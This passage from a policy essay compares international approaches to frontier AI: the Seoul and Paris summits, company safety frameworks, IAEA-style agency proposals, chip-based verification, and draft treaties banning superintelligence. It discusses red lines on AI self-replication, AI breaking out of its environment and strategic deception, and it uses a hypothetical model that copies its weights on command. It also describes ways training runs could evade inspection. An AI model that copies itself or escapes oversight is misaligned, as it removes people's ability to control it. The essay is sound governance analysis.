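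Twenty-seven states therefore reached the level of signing a non-binding text for the regulated tier, but their score for prohibitions did not change. The signatories included the United States, Britain, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia. Chinese representatives took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not sign. Nobody in Seoul offered governments the Beijing prohibitions together with these duties, so we cannot tell from the signatures whether governments would have supported the combination.

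### The example model under Venice and Seoul

The example model from the opening section, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, copies its weights on command and gives a novice some help with a pathogen. It is unclear whether this crosses either red line as worded in Beijing. That matters less under the Venice proposals, which would require a safety case for any model that comes close to a red line, and this one is close to two. The developer would have to show, for instance, that the model never copies itself unprompted, and might also need independent experts' approval before training it further.

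The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the developer would first check whether they apply. By late 2026 a model of this size may well have fallen below that threshold, even though its help with a pathogen would be as dangerous as before.

Suppose a company has a frontier model and has set its risk threshold at giving a novice meaningful help to make a biological weapon. If tests show that the model exceeds the threshold, the company can add a filter for questions about pathogens, restrict the server's outgoing connections, judge the remaining risk tolerable and release the model. A competitor with an identical model might have set its threshold at help useful to an expert, and could release the model unchanged. Both companies would have kept their Seoul commitments, and the ministerial statement places no obligation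 on either.

### No thresholds in Paris

In November 2024, before the French summit, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links governments' testing bodies, issued a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The network's members agreed that assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other qualities, according to MLex's *International AI safety network agrees ‘aspects’ for advanced risk assessment, collaboration* (2024). The agreement covered how to assess risks but did not set a limit on acceptable risk.

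France had meanwhile renamed the event the AI Action Summit, which RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes as an unexpected turn for the series. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and development. It contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to develop them. The signatories only "note" that companies made the Seoul commitments.

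The first list of signatories to the Paris summit declaration, issued on 11 February 2025, has 57 countries, including China and 21 of the 27 that signed in Seoul. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States and Britain declined to sign, but some of the other four may have joined later, since TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) counted 61 countries three days afterwards. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported. A British spokesperson had nearly the opposite complaint, that the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

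Paris thus attracted more than twice as many countries as Seoul with a text that committed them to less. This fits the trade-off between broad and deep agreements only loosely, because France had gathered participants from over 100 countries and the subject had changed. The change in which major powers signed is more informative. Both the United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit, in November 2023. Of the two, only the United States signed the Seoul statement, and only China signed the one in Paris.

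No group of governments appears to have published shared thresholds for severe risk since then.

### Company frameworks as private red lines

Without shared thresholds, anyone looking for a halting condition had to look mainly in the companies' own frameworks, many of which were late. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker, published after the February 2025 deadline, which found that six companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that four more companies had joined by November 2025, and that eight of the 20 had no published framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines.

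In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was outside the Seoul group, released a framework with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and, below them, early-warning indicators, much as the Venice statement had proposed. The framework covers seven areas of risk, including self-replication and strategic deception, and an accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 models against it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after Seoul on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The researchers concede that low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, and they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. But a company that adopted every good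 practice already found in its competitors' frameworks would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty.

The study found that most companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, the danger behind several of the Beijing lines, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, so the first company to release a dangerous model would relax the limit for the others.

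Some laws give these documents limited legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A company can also rewrite its framework, and the researchers found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had sorted models into safety levels, each with required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a temporary halt to training "if our AI scaling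 outstrips our ability to comply" with safety procedures. The policy set a definite consequence, but it was still a threshold in the sense used here because safeguards could lift the pause.

Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a switch from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

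The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, however, because if a developer stops alone while its competitors carry on, it gives up its position without removing the danger. Finland and its neighbours left the landmine ban for a similar reason. Anthropic may even have complied with the clause that let the Seoul signatories' approaches evolve, since it announced the change and gave reasons.

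In April 2026, two months after Anthropic's change, the fifth Dialogue met in London. Its participants expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The request suggests that no such thresholds existed yet. Tsinghua AIR, the Beijing institute that Zhang founded, published the full text in a news item, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

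The London statement contains no red lines. It proposes delays, which need not be permanent, to give defenders time to repair flaws. Two years earlier, in Beijing, the Dialogues had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. According to participants in the London meeting, frontier systems could by then find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Enforcing the Beijing red line might have meant withdrawing some of those systems, which the London signatories did not ask for.

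## Proposals for an international agency modelled on the IAEA

Under the Seoul commitments, each company measures its own models against thresholds it chose. The best-known proposal for outside inspection is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear regime prohibits some activities and regulates others, and almost every country has accepted both.

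### How the nuclear bargain works

The IAEA predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose ban on acquiring nuclear weapons it polices. Its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, created the agency to spread civilian nuclear technology. A country could ask for help obtaining uranium, equipment or finance for a reactor. In return, the country promised not to use the help for any military purpose and agreed to inspections.

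The ban came almost twelve years later, in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to make or acquire one, and they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and other parties agree to share equipment and knowledge. No party may supply them with nuclear material unless safeguards cover it, so a country that refuses inspection also loses most of its suppliers. The five countries that had already tested a bomb promise only not to pass it on and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

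Safeguards work in four steps:

1. The country negotiates a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which must enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks.
2. It declares all its nuclear material and facilities and hands over the design information, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains.
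3. Inspectors compare each plant's records with the country's reports, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras.
4. If they find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors tells the country to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

Routine inspections cover only certain points in declared facilities, so a government could run one plant openly and hide another, much as Iraq did before 1991. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement, addresses this problem. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, it gives inspectors access to everything from uranium mines to waste sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples in places the country never declared.

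In Iran's case the agency has gone through all four steps with little effect. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites that month, and inspectors have had no access to the key facilities since, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, and the fate of that stockpile is uncertain. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto sanctions, so it is largely symbolic.

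The NPT sets no limit on uranium enrichment, so a country can legally come close to a weapon while under inspection. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. This in effect added a capability threshold well below the red line.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) attracted more countries than either landmine treaty. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. The regulated tier, which permits civilian nuclear work under safeguards, probably helped attract members, but mainly because it came with reactors and fuel that governments wanted. A country that accepts rules on autonomous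 weapons gets only similar restraint from others in return. Many NPT members also gave up little, since they had no prospect of building a bomb.

### Three designs without a ban

Three proposals from 2023 adapted this model to AI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for systems far more capable than people. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, compared four possible institutions. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues, described a single institution in detail.

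| Design | What it bans outright | What it licenses or restricts | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regime | Nuclear weapons, for all but five parties | Civilian nuclear activity, under safeguards | IAEA inspectors |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | The international agency |
| Ho and colleagues | Nothing | Left open, with licences as one option | Possibly the international body |
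| Trager and colleagues | No AI system, but members refuse trade with uncertified countries | Frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres | National regulators, whom the international body audits |

None of the three proposals includes a red line. They include inspections like those of the nuclear regime but not its ban, so a government could support any of them without agreeing that some AI systems should never exist.

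The agency OpenAI proposes could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. OpenAI's post gives no figure for the threshold, but it exempts all systems below it from licences and audits. It also compares the risks of the systems then available, including GPT-4, to those of other internet technologies. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a compute threshold set on that basis might well have exempted the example model, at 3 × 10^25. OpenAI expects companies to adopt the likely rules voluntarily at first and countries to legislate next. It also suggests that developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability, with the new organisation backing the agreement.

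Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against trying to stop superintelligence, partly because this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Their company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Their own proposal faces the same difficulty, because an agency would still have to find unlicensed projects.

Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, were more cautious. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization, the closest of their institutions to the IAEA, would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive body would check each country's laws and how well it enforces them, and the most intrusive would detect and inspect large data centres. The researchers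 expected consensus to be harder to reach on more intrusive monitoring.

The researchers also proposed a scientific commission, a joint safety research project, and a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop advanced AI and share it. As in the nuclear bargain, countries might accept rules in return for access to this AI. But the researchers worried that sharing it would spread the dangers the rules are meant to contain.

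Trager and colleagues took more from civil aviation than from the IAEA. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Their International AI Organization would similarly certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to require licences for:

- developing and deploying frontier models above a set amount of training compute, for example 10^24 FLOP
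- firms that train models with more than a certain amount of compute
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

National regulators would inspect firms, though a small country could ask the organisation to monitor its firms instead. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. Sanctions of this kind often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. The proposal would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own access to the market. The Beijing scientists' plan, published seven months later, uses the same incentive by tying market access to an audit.

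The example model is at 30 times the illustrative threshold, so it would need a licence. A regulator might refuse one because of the model's help with a pathogen, but the scheme does not oblige it to. Members could make refusal mandatory by writing red lines into the certification standard. A country that licensed a model that can copy itself unprompted would then lose its certificate, and lose trade as a result. This would give the prohibition an enforcement mechanism, which the Beijing statement left vague. It might also put off countries that would have joined for the licensing rules alone.

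The threat works only if the largest markets take part. Trager and colleagues concede that if one key country left, others could follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

### Chips, weights and uranium

The analogy with nuclear regulation rests mainly on chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are physical objects that few countries can make, so a regulator can try to count them and track where they go. But inspectors can measure how close uranium is to weapons grade, whereas examining a chip doesn't show whether it is used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films.

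The amount of uranium needed for a bomb of a given design stays constant, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Trager and colleagues therefore expected regulators to adjust their threshold, but each reduction brings more developers under the licensing system.

Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training the example model would take 10,000 chips about 87 days, which would be hard to hide. At the fast end of the estimates cited in *The Closing Window*, an equally capable model would need only 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, which 900 chips could perform in 16 days. Under the illustrative thresholds, neither that later model nor its data centre would need a licence.

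Model weights are even less like uranium. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by comparing a plant's records with what it holds. If the records show 50 kg and the scales show 40, 10 kg is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. An AI agency would therefore have to concentrate on the period before and during training, and on the security of the weights afterwards. It would have no practical way to recall weights once a developer had published them.

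International inspectors could leak secrets. According to Trager and colleagues, some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets, which is one reason their plan leaves the most advanced firms to domestic regulators. Domestic inspections are less credible, however. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less convincing. Under their plan, the United States and China would inspect their own firms, and outsiders would judge only the quality of each country's regulator.

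Private ownership seems to be a smaller obstacle. NPT safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear activity in a country, whoever owns the plant, and the IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. The greater obstacle is that the NPT bans nuclear weapons only for countries that did not already have them, whereas a red line for frontier AI would have to bind the leading countries, the United States and China.

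Military projects are another gap. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because they expect arms control to take longer than civilian rules. A government could exploit this by moving a forbidden or unlicensed project from a company into a ministry. The nuclear powers at least agreed that nobody else should have nuclear weapons. The major powers' interests diverge more on AI, although all of them have reason to keep catastrophic abilities away from small groups.

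The IAEA's slow development also counts against the analogy, since four decades passed between its Statute and the Additional Protocol. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, leaving the standards themselves for later. Ho and colleagues doubted that international standard-setting could keep pace and suggested that a smaller group of states might have to deal with urgent risks first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's work on deep treaties also supports starting with a smaller group, but countries that had no say in the rules may be harder to recruit afterwards.

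The IAEA's record is better than Quartz suggested in 2023, when it objected that the agency's mixed record offers little reassurance about an AI regulator. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year. But a few failures could matter more with AI, because one dangerous model can be copied and spread. The last step in nuclear enforcement, referral to the Security Council, would also be useless against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both can veto any action there. Other countries could impose trade restrictions without the Council, but they would have to give up American or Chinese AI.

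### Checking how developers use chips

Researchers have since worked on the inspection problem in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that reported test results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task much as the IAEA does. Inspectors must establish that chips are used as the developer declares, and that there are no undeclared uses or hidden data centres.

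Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what they compute
- devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- sensors that measure, for instance, power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing
- whistleblower programmes
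- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

If a company declared that a data centre had spent a month answering customers' questions, the traffic between the centre's chips should match that claim. Training a large model usually involves much heavier traffic, so a secret training run would probably show up. Secure equipment could analyse the traffic and reveal only whether the company had kept the rules, which would partly address the worry about stolen secrets.

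Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence soonest, because these need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The hardware methods could leave less room for error, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around them until engineers made substantial progress on many open problems.

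All six methods are designed for operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss the 16-day run on 900 chips. They are also better at checking quantities, such as compute, than at checking whether a model is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses compute thresholds in place of its preferred rule, international approval of a safety case, because the science of AI safety is too immature for that rule. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed under a compute limit does not prove that the limit addresses the risk. To enforce a red line on self-replication, inspectors would have to test the model itself and then confirm that the version they tested is the one in use.

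Like the 2023 designs, the treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that require advance approval of training runs would need a way to detect runs that nobody submitted.

### From an agency to a dialogue

In June 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's post, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he "would be favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, SBS reported. He added that only member states could create one. His remark doesn't count as support from any country, since he doesn't speak for any of them.

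That October he convened an advisory body of 39 experts from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, discusses an international AI agency but does not recommend creating one immediately. States might need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks become more serious and more concentrated, according to the report. Its seven recommendations are a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would require a government to admit inspectors, which probably made them easier to support.

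States created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the advisory body's report with helping to bring both about. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report on risks and opportunities. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) finds that the forum's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all members accept.

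Neither body can inspect a data centre, license a model or ban one. Governments have in effect set up the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, but not the governance organisation. Attending the Dialogue therefore doesn't change a country's scores.

At the Geneva session Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to build countries' capacity to use AI. These resemble the IAEA's original offer of technical help, but countries had to accept inspection to get that help. If they can get AI assistance without a similar condition, a future agency will have less to bargain with.

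According to the Center on International Cooperation, debate sharpened in September 2026 as researchers and executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, publicly warned about increasingly capable systems and disagreed over whether development should slow. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts are needed in response to such warnings. The 2026 leaders' call for control includes a request to explore an international institution, which commits its supporters to much less than the inspectorate OpenAI outlined in 2023.

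Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Prior work on verification would matter a great deal then, since governments would have little time to design an inspection system.

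On 24 November 2026, shortly before leaving office, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wanted states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with "credible and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned public trust because their makers were held accountable. In Xinhua's account, he no longer spoke of an agency and did not say who would provide the oversight. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, has a veto in the Council.

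His requests about frontier models all concerned duties. He made absolute demands only about military uses, insisting that humans alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that humans always keep control over decisions about life and death.

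## Draft treaties that ban superintelligence and license weaker systems

The IAEA-style designs of 2023 would license powerful AI but ban none of it. Some researchers and campaigners thought this too weak and drafted agreements that forbid the most capable systems and regulate the tier below. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They don't expect present methods to be enough to control such a system, so they would stop development well before it reaches that level.

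### What the drafts would forbid

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan would prohibit building superintelligence, building AI that can break out of its environment, and using AI to improve other AI. Other powerful systems would need a licence and a "safety justification", which resembles a safety case. The plan aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and a treaty would extend the rules beyond the first countries to adopt them.

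Those prohibitions depend on what a system can do, but an earlier treaty draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, based its limits on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* places a moratorium on systems above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, probabilistic risk assessments and outside audits.

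Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would set the limit a thousand times higher. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 and last revised in March 2025, he argues that no one should build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, and that people should build other kinds of AI instead. His example caps training at 10^27 FLOP and running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The United States would begin with a pause, and licensing would follow.

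Aguirre's plan relies on the chips themselves for much of its enforcement. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop after a set amount of computing until someone renews their licence. If a government ignored the caps, its imported chips might therefore stop working.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models that already exist when it takes effect could be trained further with at most 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

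Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need a licence in all but name:

1. Its government reports the run in advance to the agreement's technical body, with the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.
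4. The technical body can monitor the training and order a pause if the model shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

Governments would also have 120 days to register all chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s and move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore train a small model in secret, but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

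The agreement has no end date. It would last until, for instance, researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips from members. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage or seize its chips, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was proportionate and stopped once the danger had passed. Members that broke the rules would face the same measures.

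### The example model under each draft

| Draft | Banned | Allowed under duties | The example model (3 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that can break out, AI that improves AI | Other powerful systems, with a licence and a safety justification | Depends on what tests show |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
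| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP, or running above 10^20 FLOP per second | Systems below the caps | Allowed under licence |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless it already exists |

ControlAI's answer depends on the model's behaviour. The example model copies its weights to another server when told to, which probably doesn't count as breaking out if the person giving the instruction controls both machines. If tests showed that it could also get onto a server without permission, it would cross the red line regardless of its size. Otherwise, the developer could apply for a licence, but would have to justify the model's help with a pathogen.

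The MIRI draft would ban training the model, even if it proved harmless, because it is 30 times over the limit. But a company that had trained it the day before the agreement took effect could keep running it on monitored chips. The model's copying and its help with a pathogen would not obviously change that, because the draft mostly controls training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model that is dangerous to run already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive.

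The model uses 3% of Aguirre's training cap, but *Keep the Future Human* also counts the computing used to produce a model's training data. If another AI produced the data, the count includes the computing behind that AI too, back to the point where a human made a significant change. If the example model learned from text written by a larger model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, the example model's total would, on a literal reading, be 1.03 × 10^27 FLOP, and it would be illegal. This rule makes it harder to get around the cap by training a small model on a large one's answers, although inspectors would have to trace where the data came from.

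### Why the drafts use compute

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but a red line on behaviour often takes effect only once the forbidden system exists, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts.

Superintelligence is also particularly hard to test for, because the MIRI draft defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no tester could safely wait for a positive result. The draft instead creates a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would need to prove only how much computing took place. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same clause.

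### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slow end of the range cited earlier. They note that the transformer architecture behind today's language models gave about two years' progress by itself. Today, 16 hidden H100s would need two years to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run. At the assumed rate, the same chips would need only 81 days to train an equally capable model two years from now.

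The draft would also ban or control research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that makes chips harder to monitor. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, and cite American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting chips alone would fail. The head of the technical body could also lower the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

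This is the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the hardest to verify. A hidden data centre uses a lot of electricity, but a few people working on a new training method may need only ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Without a research ban, a fixed cap can quickly become irrelevant. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less. On those figures, Aguirre's cap is at least ten times higher than what these models used, so it would have stopped none of them unless the computing behind their training data pushed them over it.

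MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP has a similar problem on a smaller scale. When MIRI set it, the limit ruled out new models like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If training became three times as efficient over a year, a developer could match such a model within the limit. Scher and colleagues expected this and left the number open to revision.

### Harmless models

A compute limit low enough to be safe will also block harmless models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the MIRI draft would forbid training another like it. Scher and colleagues accept this. Since nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, they think setting the limit too high is worse than setting it too low.

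They also let the technical body make exceptions for larger training runs, such as those for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so a Brazilian hospital that wanted a large diagnostic model would need the consent of both governments. Aguirre's higher cap avoids most of these cases, but it would also allow nearly everything companies now train.

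### Two countries with a veto

A ban on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made an agreement but did not enforce it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

MIRI therefore gives the United States and China most of the power. They form the initial executive council, which decides by consensus and can amend the agreement without other members' approval. In the weapons talks in Geneva, any of 128 parties can block a text, and the drafts grew weaker. With only two vetoes, a strict agreement would be easier to reach and to update. But other countries would get access to chips and protection from a danger they may not believe in, and in exchange they would accept rules that Washington and Beijing could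 rewrite.

The arrangement also makes the agreement hard to enforce against its two most important members. Surprise inspections need the council's consensus, so either member could block them on its own territory. Inspectors already stationed at declared sites, and each country's own spies, would partly make up for this. If either country bombed the other's data centres, it would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the threat of bombing mainly restrains smaller states.

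OpenAI argued in 2023 that superintelligence would be hard to stop because it gets cheaper to build each year and more groups are trying. But MIRI's researchers conclude from similar facts that governments should act while frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. They answer the fear that their scheme would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence itself could give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, governments would gain powers over chips and researchers long before the danger arrived.

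Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They outline stages that begin with a joint declaration, a hotline and shared information about large training runs, and end with the full agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a milder, conditional treaty, under which developers who cross a compute threshold would take on duties instead of facing an automatic ban.

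### OpenAI's movable limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits of a different kind in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

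According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. This makes them thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments rather than red lines, except that companies would share them. Altman and Brockman come closest to a prohibition in their conditional promise that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

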